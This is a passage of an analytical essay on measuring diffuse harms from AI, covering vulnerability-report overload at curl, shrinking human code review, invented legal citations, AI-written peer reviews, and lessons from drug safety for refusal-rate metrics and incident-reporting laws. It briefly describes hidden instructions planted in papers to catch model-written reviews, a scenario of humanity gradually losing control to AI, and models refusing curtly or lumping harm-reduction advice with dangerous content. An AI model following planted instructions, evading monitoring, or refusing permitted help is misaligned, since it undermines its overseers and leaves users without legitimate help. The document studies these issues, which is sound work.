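The stages don't form a strict sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside review.

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the same project's public ledger, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while Garrity's includes only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger. About 12% of reported flaws therefore have a fix by Anthropic's count, and 4% by Garrity's.

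Meanwhile, the share of reviewed findings that were valid rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic added 11,813 findings but marked only 15 more as fixed. Findings marked as duplicates, which create extra work, rose from 2 to 1,670. Garrity attributes this rise to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report the same flaw.

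Some of this criticism is too harsh. Patches take time, and many of the reports were recent. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, so it has an interest in the argument. But the 94.2% figure covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and its count of valid findings includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Even if the figure were exactly right for all 37,966 findings, it would not measure how many flaws maintainers have time to repair.

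### What happened at curl

The free data-transfer program curl has billions of installations, and its recent history lets us separate the effects of volume from those of error. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that in September 2025 the project received three or four security reports a week, which seven maintainers assessed. Each assessment could take anywhere from hours to several days.

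Over the following months, many people sent in AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. On February 1, 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting real flaws. The problem was mainly the models' errors, which an accuracy test could have revealed in advance.

The errors then became much rarer, but the overload got worse. By April, maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). But reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. In October, *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) called the reports "typically accurate and correct", though far too wordy. That same month, about ten new reports arrived per day over one weekend and the days after it (Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026).

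Since October 26, the curl project has asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) says the number of reports is the only reason for the change, and admits that the new policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws. Users of curl bear that risk even if they have never used a language model.

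Better reports can even make a queue longer. In an invented example, a bogus report takes half an hour to dismiss and a real one takes five hours to understand and fix. If 5% of 80 reports are real, they take 58 hours in total. If half are real, they take 220 hours. The extra work is worth doing, since it fixes 40 flaws instead of 4, but the maintainers have to find the time. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, similarly writes that curl's higher-quality reports take longer to process.

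Anthropic also had too few reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and announces a free scanner for projects. Projects that join can sort through the findings themselves, which moves some of the work to maintainers. The curl project joined and received 45 findings. By the November 14 issue of Stenberg's newsletter, the team considered five to be vulnerabilities and almost all of the rest to be ordinary bugs. The scanner was right 11% of the time if only vulnerabilities count, and nearly always if ordinary bugs count too, but the team had to read all 45 findings either way.

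### Code that fewer people read

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per developer had doubled. The company's total was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review.

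Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests at the start of that period, there were 310 at the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The share that drew a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%, but the number on the same scale rose from 39 to about 65 because there were so many more pull requests. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

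He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. That is good evidence against a sudden fall in quality, and automated reviewers may well catch mistakes that a tired colleague would miss. But reversals don't capture every defect, and review also spreads knowledge of the code among the staff. If a programmer leaves and nobody else has read the changes, the company may not discover the lost knowledge until something breaks, even if every change passed when tested on its own.

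People may also be reading human-written code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from early 2024, including on pull requests with no detectable use of AI. Fewer comments suggest less attention, though automated tools could already have raised the obvious points.

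More code doesn't necessarily mean that users get more software. In work that MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. The likely reason is that a release also needs people to decide what to build, test it and agree that it is ready. We can therefore infer little about an organization's output from how well a model performs one step, although this finding doesn't show that AI harmed anyone.

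### Courts and invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. The database passed 100 entries in the spring of 2025 and 500 that November. These are plain errors, so it is natural to expect the number of new entries to fall as models hallucinate less. But the hallucination rate is only one of the quantities involved:

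*recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share that nobody corrects before filing × share that a court notices and writes about*

If the share of AI-written filings with an invented citation fell by three quarters while the number of such filings rose fivefold, recorded cases would rise by a quarter, assuming nothing else changed. Other things probably would change, though. Lawyers, like the office staff, may check less as errors become rarer, while opponents who have read about the problem have more reason to look for them. Judges might also stop mentioning invented citations once they became routine, and the count would then fall even if the filings had not improved.

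Many of the database's entries concern people who represented themselves. Some of them could not have written a legal argument without AI, and a few presumably had good cases, so the growth in filings has benefits. It also gives judges more to read, even when the filings are accurate. The database records neither effect. If models stopped making up cases, the database would stop growing, but judges could still have twice as much to read.

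### Who reviews the reviewers?

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, usually unpaid and against a deadline. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The estimates were higher for reviews submitted close to the deadline. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, judged that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). These figures don't give a growth rate, because the first is a share of text and the second is a share of reviews.

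The number of papers was also rising. ICLR received fewer than 12,000 submissions for its 2025 conference and more than 19,000 for 2026. The growth of the field explains some of the increase, and nobody knows how much is due to AI.

Each paper gets about four reviews because editors want several independent opinions. AI-written reviews can reduce that independence even when each one is accurate and more thorough than a hurried human review. If AI writes 21% of reviews and conferences assign them at random, about a fifth of papers will get at least two. The hiring experiments showed that models tend to make the same mistakes, so those two reviews may amount to little more than one opinion, which grading each review separately would not reveal.

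Conferences responded quickly. ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the results. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set two policies for reviewers in 2026, one of which banned language models. Its organizers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model add telltale phrases to a review, and rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors had broken the ban when reviewing other papers. This method catches only reviewers who paste a whole paper into a model and don't read the result carefully, so it probably missed many others.

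AI can also help reviewers do their own work better. In a randomized experiment at ICLR 2025, organizers sent some reviewers AI-written suggestions about vague or mistaken comments, and 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews.

### If institutions stop needing people

In all these cases, people are overloaded because the institution still needs them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry about what happens when that need disappears. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote, buy and complain, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each organization has a reason to use it, and any that hold back lose to competitors. People then have less to bargain with.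 Losing influence in one area also weakens them in others, for example when companies with few employees spend their profits on changing the law. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could eventually lose control of its future permanently, even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone or gave a harmful answer.

The premise that institutions serve people because they need those people has some historical support. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its taxpayers, and *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Rich countries also spend heavily on retired people whose labour they don't need, but this counts against the premise less than it might seem to, because pensioners vote and most workers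 expect to become pensioners. Being needed seems to help people get good treatment, but nobody knows how much of that treatment would remain if they were no longer needed.

The argument also depends on AI taking over nearly all the important steps, including supervision. As long as some step needs a human, the people who can do it may become more valuable, as curl's maintainers have. Effects on employment so far don't settle whether AI will replace people that widely. But overload gives an institution a reason to hand more steps to AI. The software company in He and colleagues' study handled its extra pull requests largely by having machines review them.

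Competition puts more pressure on some institutions than others to reduce human oversight. A software company that insisted on careful human review of every change might lose customers to a faster rival. Courts have no such rival, and a legislature can require a human judge no matter how cheap the alternative is. Armies face pressure more like the software company's, since a country that kept humans in every decision might fear an enemy that didn't.

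The hardest premise to defend is that people would fail to stop the process while they still could. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and they could use that vote to tax the owners of AI systems or reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues reply that governments might by then depend on AI companies for revenue, and that AI might shape the public debate voters rely on to make up their minds. This is possible, but it is a forecast about politics over many years. The cases above show that institutions change under pressure from acceptable outputs, but not that people lose control of those institutions.

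### Is this just what new technology does?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect a much slower transformation. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and organizations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and work around it, not just replace the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and think these delays will give institutions time to adapt.

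The study of the software company supports them in part. After staff started using AI, their output rose by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The old code seems to have limited the gains, as the old factory did. Adoption was still fast. The company labelled few pull requests as written by AI before June 2025 and about 90% by April 2026.

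Security agencies have also begun to adapt. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA discontinued its weekly bulletin of new flaws in September and told federal bodies to prioritize by real-world risk. Prioritizing can help a lot when attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. If 8 of the 80 weekly reports in the queue example are serious and the maintainers can recognize them at once, those 8 never have to wait long, even though the backlog still grows by 30 a week. But recognizing them is difficult. According to an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

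The flood may also level off by itself. Researchers at Cisco's security unit Talos, whose work Hinton describes, expect this once AI has worked through the old code, but Stenberg saw no sign of it at curl in October and expected no decrease for several months. Some official responses have lagged. By Google's count, monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August, and in August the US standards agency NIST was still asking the public how to modernize its vulnerability database, according to Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

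These adaptations make permanent collapse under the volume of submissions look unlikely. They are weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because replacing human reviewers with machines is itself a way to adapt. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice and object but wouldn't change the direction of change. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the related risks of inequality, concentrated power and eroding trust more important than the catastrophes that many AI researchers fear. None of these three risks would show up in a hallucination rate.

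They also expect directing and supervising AI to make up a growing share of human work, which would keep people necessary. That depends on whether people actually check what the AI does. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after the surge, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read every line and found nothing to add. If the others approved code without reading it, the company could remove that step without losing much.

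## What does drug safety show about harms that trials miss?

The software company may not know for years whether the code nobody read does any damage. Drug regulators often face a similar delay, because a medicine can pass every test before approval and later be found to have harmed people. Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, began largely in response to thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies. In 1964 Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme, which collects doctors' reports of suspected side effects.

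Regulators still need such schemes because clinical trials are small, short and selective. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Many trials last only months, although patients may take the drug for years. Researchers also tend to exclude people with other serious illnesses, who may be at the greatest risk and may get the drug once it is on sale. They record only what happens to the patients in the trial, so they usually can't detect harm to anyone else.

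### Vioxx and the heart attacks nobody could attribute

In 1999, Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller for arthritis, as Vioxx. Older painkillers such as naproxen can cause ulcers and bleeding in the stomach, and Merck wanted a drug that didn't. *Comparison of upper gastrointestinal toxicity of rofecoxib and naproxen* (2000) reports the VIGOR trial, which randomly assigned 8,076 patients to one drug or the other for a median of nine months. Patients on rofecoxib had 2.1 serious stomach and upper bowel events per 100 patient-years, compared with 4.5 for those on naproxen. But 0.4% of the patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

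The trial had no placebo group, so the gap could have arisen because rofecoxib caused heart attacks or because naproxen prevented them. Merck kept selling rofecoxib while researchers argued about which explanation was right.

The clearest evidence of rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk came from APPROVe, a trial of whether three years of the drug would stop growths from returning in the bowel. The trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo in 2,586 patients. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports 46 confirmed blood-clot events, mostly heart attacks and strokes, in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, so patients on rofecoxib had 1.92 times the risk (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The investigators stopped the trial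 on September 30, 2004, two months before its planned end, and Merck withdrew the drug.

An individual doctor could hardly have noticed this. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.3 clot events over a year if they all took rofecoxib and 0.16 if none did. Most such doctors would see no event either way. Those who saw one would have little reason to blame the drug, because heart attacks are common at that age. Thalidomide's harm was easier to detect, despite the terrible delay, because the malformations it caused were otherwise very rare.

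Even the trial could have missed the harm if it had counted only deaths or had been shorter. Ten patients died in each group, and the rates of clot events were similar for the first 18 months. It is doubtful that the drug was safe during those months. Bresalier and colleagues made the 18-month comparison after seeing the data, and the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), found the results compatible with a risk that rose early. With so few events, a trial can easily fail to show a difference that exists.

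The trial also excluded people who had recently had a heart attack or stroke. About 9% of participants had a history of symptomatic artery disease, and these were the patients whose risk doctors most needed to know. Their estimated relative risk was 9.59, compared with 1.58 for everyone else, but the higher estimate may be badly wrong because its confidence interval runs from 1.36 to 416.

*Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham et al., 2005) used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider, to study what happened in ordinary use. Among about 1.4 million members who had taken painkillers of this kind, 8,143 had a serious heart attack or died suddenly from heart disease. The study matched these people with similar members who hadn't, and compared which drugs each group had been taking. The odds of one of these events were 1.59 times as high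 for rofecoxib users as for users of celecoxib, a similar drug. For high doses of rofecoxib the ratio was 3.58, though only 18 people in the comparison were taking that much.

Graham and colleagues also estimated the total toll, with a calculation much like the one for scaling up an AI failure rate:

*extra cases = patient-years of use × background rate × (relative risk − 1)*

Rofecoxib caused an estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, where people had filled about 107 million prescriptions for it, 17.6% of them for high doses. The estimate combines these prescription figures with relative risks from Merck's own trials (2 for the standard dose and 5 for high doses) and a background rate of 7.9 to 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years.

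That range is uncertain because it depends on the comparison group. It implies about 7.3 million patient-years of use. If we instead use the odds ratios that Graham and colleagues found when they compared rofecoxib users with people who had stopped taking such painkillers (1.23 and 3.00), the same formula gives about 31,000 to 49,000. Both estimates are large for a drug whose excess risk in APPROVe was less than one event per 100 patient-years.

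Pooling existing trial data might have revealed the harm sooner. MDedge, a medical news site, describes a 2009 analysis in which Ross and colleagues pooled 30 of Merck's trials. The placebo-controlled results available by June 2001 already showed a 35% higher risk of death or a cardiovascular event, right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Merck called the methods flawed, and all the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing the company. But pooling is a sensible way to look for a common harm, since each trial may be too small to reveal it.

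### Better heartbeats, more deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Many doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide, which suppressed the extra beats, because they assumed that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. It enrolled only patients in whom one of the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned them to stay on that drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated.

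Non-fatal problems such as fainting and new heart failure were about equally common in the two groups. A doctor who checked the heartbeat and asked about side effects would have been reassured by both.

Doctors used the suppression of extra heartbeats as a surrogate measure for survival. Extra beats predicted death, and the drugs reduced them, but doctors lacked evidence that reducing them *with these drugs* would reduce deaths.

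### Prentice's test, applied to refusals

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it must have no effect on the true outcome, and the reverse must hold too. In practice this comes down to two main requirements. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment must tell us nothing more:

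*risk of outcome, given surrogate and treatment = risk of outcome, given surrogate*

(Prentice also has to rule out the unusual case where a treatment's effects on the surrogate exactly cancel out.) The second requirement fails if a treatment affects the outcome without going through the surrogate. CAST patients on the drugs had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often, so the drugs must have had another effect that was deadly.

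For an AI system, the treatment might be a switch from an old model to a new one, with the harmless response rate as the surrogate and the number of drug overdoses among users as the outcome. The rate passes Prentice's test only if two models with the same rate always lead to the same number of overdoses. But a new model with the same rate could lead to a different number. It might be cheaper, so that ten times as many people ask it about drugs. It might also give worse answers to permitted medical questions, or refuse so curtly that users go to a more dangerous website.

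Even the definition of a failure can stop the failure rate from tracking harm. Prentice discusses a plan to judge breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of "advanced" cancer instead of deaths. The definition of advanced has to be broad enough that cancers outside it are almost never fatal, but narrow enough that screening doesn't change a woman's chance of dying once she has an advanced cancer. These requirements are in tension, as they are for AI graders. Anthropic's strict grading of answers about illegal drugs makes dangerous answers less likely to pass, but it also puts advice on safer injection in the same category as a drug recipe. If two models fail equally often, one may therefore still do far more harm.

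Prentice emphasized that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate when comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a refusal rate might be a good surrogate for comparing two filters on one model, if the outcome is how often that model gives someone instructions for a weapon. SecureBio used refusals in roughly this way when it found the gap in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. The case for using refusal rates to compare models with different abilities, prices or personalities is much weaker. Nobody has shown that refusal rates meet even the first requirement when the outcome is something like dependence.

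*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the test probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial protocols, describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. These criticisms seem fair, because hardly any surrogate captures everything a treatment does. Doctors would be worse off if they ignored blood pressure because it doesn't capture every effect.

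A less demanding approach is to check across many past treatments whether those that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this to products built on language models, treating each product change as a small trial with effects on the developer's test score and on what users do. Prentice's version needs the surrogate and the outcome for the same person, which is a problem here because a developer's tests score answers, while the outcome concerns people. The less demanding approach avoids this problem. Schultzberg also proves that a measure can pass Prentice's test and still be useless for predicting which changes will help, or fail it and predict them perfectly.

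When Schultzberg tried the method on 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments by a media site, test scores predicted the effect on readers only weakly. Under the resulting decision rule, every change needed a live experiment. Headlines are very different from safety, so we can infer little from this about refusal rates. But it shows that measuring test scores and outcomes precisely doesn't guarantee that the scores will be useful for predicting the outcomes.

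A strong link can also look weak if both effects are measured noisily. In one of Schultzberg's illustrations, the test explains 60% of the variation in the true outcomes but appears to explain only 24%. Grading by another model can distort the estimates further, and may even reverse the sign of an effect if the grader is more accurate on one version than on the other. A developer who starts releasing changes based on test scores alone also stops collecting evidence that the scores still predict true outcomes. Schultzberg proposes running live experiments on a random sample of those changes.

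Hardly anyone seems to have collected such evidence on actual harm for AI safety tests. OpenAI came closest when it compared its system-card tests with live traffic, but it measured how often the model misbehaved, not what happened to anyone afterwards. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that halving a toxicity score may not halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has calibrated the scale against real outcomes. It also found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test only isolated, single-turn exchanges.

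### A true rate in the wrong setting

Porter and Jick (1980) published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 received at least one narcotic painkiller. Among those with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction, or about one for every 3,000 patients who received the drugs.

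There is no particular reason to think Porter and Jick miscounted. But their letter covered patients in hospital, where staff control the dose and most stays are short, and it had no data on what happened after patients went home. Doctors later prescribed opioids to millions of people with chronic pain, who took them at home for months or years. A review by Vowles and colleagues (2015) put the average rate of addiction among chronic pain patients at 8% to 12%. If that is right, their rate was about 300 times the one in the letter.

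In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) found 608 citations of the letter, with a sizable increase after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. Other letters published in the same journal around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 articles, 72.2% cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 80.8% didn't mention that the patients it described had been in hospital. According to one of the articles, quoted by CBS News, pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction".

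Leung and colleagues think this pattern contributed to the opioid crisis in North America. In a *BMJ* editorial, Becker calls the letter flawed and has no doubt that faulty reasoning and cognitive bias helped cause the crisis in the United States. Drug companies also used published research to promote opioids. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* found that 15 scientific articles appeared in 3,666 documents supporting inaccurate claims, including that opioids are rarely addictive.

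People can likewise apply an AI developer's safety rates to settings where they weren't measured. Suppose a company built a tutoring app on the API without Anthropic's safety instructions, then told schools that Claude Fable 5.1 fails on less than half a percent of harmful requests. That figure is accurate for claude.ai, but the failure rate on the API was much higher, and neither test involved 12-year-olds in a classroom.

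### Harm to people who never took the drug

Antibiotics cure the patient who takes them, usually with mild side effects. But each course also favours bacteria that can survive the drug, and those bacteria spread to other people. In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019*, Murray and colleagues (2022) estimated that 1.27 million people died in 2019 who would have lived if the usual drugs had worked on their infections. Many of them had presumably taken antibiotics at some point, but their own past use need not have contributed to their deaths.

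An ordinary trial may miss such harm completely. Suppose researchers in a town give half of their patients an antibiotic and half a placebo, and resistant bacteria then spread through the whole town. A year later, 4% of each group have an infection that the drug can't cure, up from 1% before the trial. The researchers see no difference between the groups and conclude that the antibiotic doesn't cause resistant infections. This is interference again, and enrolling more patients in the same town would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

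Randomizing whole communities can reveal the effect. In a trial in Niger, researchers gave young children in some villages the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year, and children in other villages a placebo. After two years, Doan and colleagues (2019) found resistance in about 12% of samples of a common throat bacterium from the treated villages, compared with 3% from the placebo villages. The drug also reduced child deaths by 13.5% in treated communities across Niger and two other countries. So a harm to others isn't necessarily a reason to stop using a drug, but someone has to weigh it against the benefits, and neither the patient nor the doctor has much reason to.

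Hospitals and public health agencies monitor antibiotic resistance by testing bacteria, without tracing each resistant infection to a prescription. The equivalent for the job applicants' cover letters would be measuring how employers hire instead of examining more letters.

### Reports without a denominator

Much of pharmacovigilance still relies on spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect a drug has caused harm. The reports are cheap to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. But most reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug, so 200 reports of liver injury could come from 10,000 users or from 10 million.

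Since they can't calculate a rate per user, analysts compare reports with other reports. A common statistic is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) described. In an invented example, a database contains these reports:

| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

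*proportional reporting ratio = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3*

Liver injury makes up three times as large a share of reports for the new drug as for the others. Evans, Waller and Davis treated a ratio of at least 2, with at least three cases and a simple test of statistical significance, as a signal worth investigating. A ratio of 3 doesn't mean that the drug triples the risk of liver injury, because the ratio can change even when the number of injuries doesn't. If a newspaper story led people to report another 60 cases they would otherwise have ignored, the ratio would rise to 8.5. If patients instead sent in 2,000 reports of headaches on the new drug, it would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear.

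Analysts could calculate the same ratio for AI models, for example to check whether delusions make up an unusually large share of complaints about one chatbot. Public collections of AI incidents exist, but many of their entries come from news reports, so famous products and dramatic stories are likely to dominate. The people affected may also not know there is anything to report, since someone rejected by ten employers can't tell that all ten used the same model.

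The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs active surveillance through its Sentinel system, which Congress ordered in 2007. Insurers and health providers keep their own records, run a standard program that the FDA sends them, and return summary counts. From these counts, the FDA knows roughly how many people took a drug (the missing denominator), how many of them went to hospital with a given problem, and how many users of a comparable drug did.

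After the blood thinner dabigatran came on the market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), all at the FDA, compared new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, an old drug whose tendency to cause bleeding was so well known that doctors seldom reported it. Bleeding in the stomach and bowel occurred 1.6 times per 100,000 days on dabigatran and 3.5 times on warfarin. Dabigatran apparently drew so many reports because it was new.

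That answer was incomplete because the simple comparison hadn't fully allowed for differences between the patients. A denominator rules out some bad inferences, but researchers still need to compare similar people. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients adjusted more carefully for these differences. It found about 28% more major bleeding in the stomach and bowel with dabigatran, but fewer strokes, less bleeding in the brain and fewer deaths.

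### What must AI developers report?

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths caused by a developer losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that define it), and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a *single* incident. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

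The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report such incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A separate reporting duty for systems with high-risk uses, such as hiring, was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 for hiring.

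On a plain reading of these definitions, the harms in the earlier examples would fare as follows.

| Harm | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone kill 60 people with a chemical weapon | Reportable | Reportable |
| One user dies after following a model's bad advice | Not reportable | Probably reportable |
| A shared hiring model rejects the same qualified people everywhere | Not reportable | Only if it breaks rights law, for instance on discrimination |
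| Students can no longer write an essay unaided | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Employers stop reading cover letters | Not reportable | Not reportable |

SB 53 excludes diffuse harm almost by definition, because its threshold applies to a single incident. That may be reasonable for an emergency office, which could do nothing useful with a report that students' writing has got worse. The EU's wording is broader because it includes indirect harm, but it still requires an incident or malfunction. Providers of high-risk systems must report one only if they find a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

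A requirement to show causation can be very hard to meet, even for physical harm. In the APPROVe trial, about 24 of the 46 clot events in the rofecoxib group would have been expected without the drug, so each patient's heart attack or stroke was slightly more likely than not to have happened anyway. A company that judged the 46 cases one at a time could honestly have concluded in every case that its drug was probably not the cause. This is why US drug companies have to report serious, unexpected reactions whether or not anyone considers the drug responsible. They and their European counterparts also file periodic reports on each drug's overall safety, where a small rise in a common problem is more likely to show up.

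The EU law comes closer to this by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks" in advance. These can include foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole, so a developer might have to consider a diffuse harm beforehand without ever having to report that it had happened.

Another California law, SB 243, will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The count is useful, but it has the same weakness as spontaneous reports. A rise could mean more distress, more users or a more sensitive detector, and the law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have. OpenAI's voluntary estimates of distress per week were more informative in that respect.

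### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

AI developers can observe far more use than drug companies can. APPROVe collected about 6,400 patient-years in more than four years. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users together accumulate that much calendar time in about four minutes. Developers also have a record of every conversation, whereas Graham and colleagues had to infer from filled prescriptions which drugs people took.

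Having more users doesn't make a slow harm appear sooner, and by the time it appears, an AI product has usually changed. Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, whereas Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated only twelve weeks after the release of Fable 5. At that pace, Anthropic would release about a dozen models during a three-year trial. Developers also revise system prompts and safeguards between releases, so even users of one model don't receive a constant treatment. Researchers could study chatbots as a class, as they do painkillers, but they might then miss a harm specific to one version.

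Chatbot use also has no obvious equivalent to a fixed dose. Patients in APPROVe took 25 milligrams a day, and Graham and colleagues found a higher risk at higher doses, which was a further reason to suspect the drug. An hour spent fixing a spreadsheet with a chatbot may have different effects from an hour spent talking to it about a divorce, and people choose both the amount and the subject for their own reasons. Even the four-week chatbot trial assigned the subject but not the time people spent.

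Kaiser could study rofecoxib because it had records of both prescriptions and hospital admissions. AI developers have the conversations, but any records of the outcomes are held by others. A hospital records a suicide attempt but probably not which chatbot the patient used. Linking the two sets of records would reveal a great deal about vulnerable people, and many users would reasonably object. No institution routinely records whether a 20-year-old can plan an argument without help, although a school or employer could test it. Some researchers have proposed an epidemiology of AI to fill such gaps.

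Finally, researchers need people to compare the users with. Kaiser had about 27,000 members on rofecoxib and hundreds of thousands on older painkillers. Students who never use a language model are becoming harder to find, and those who remain may have stricter parents, more confidence in their writing or worse internet access. They also attend the same classes as everyone else, so if their teachers have stopped setting essays because too many were machine-written, they will get less writing practice too.

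## What does social media show about counting harmful posts?

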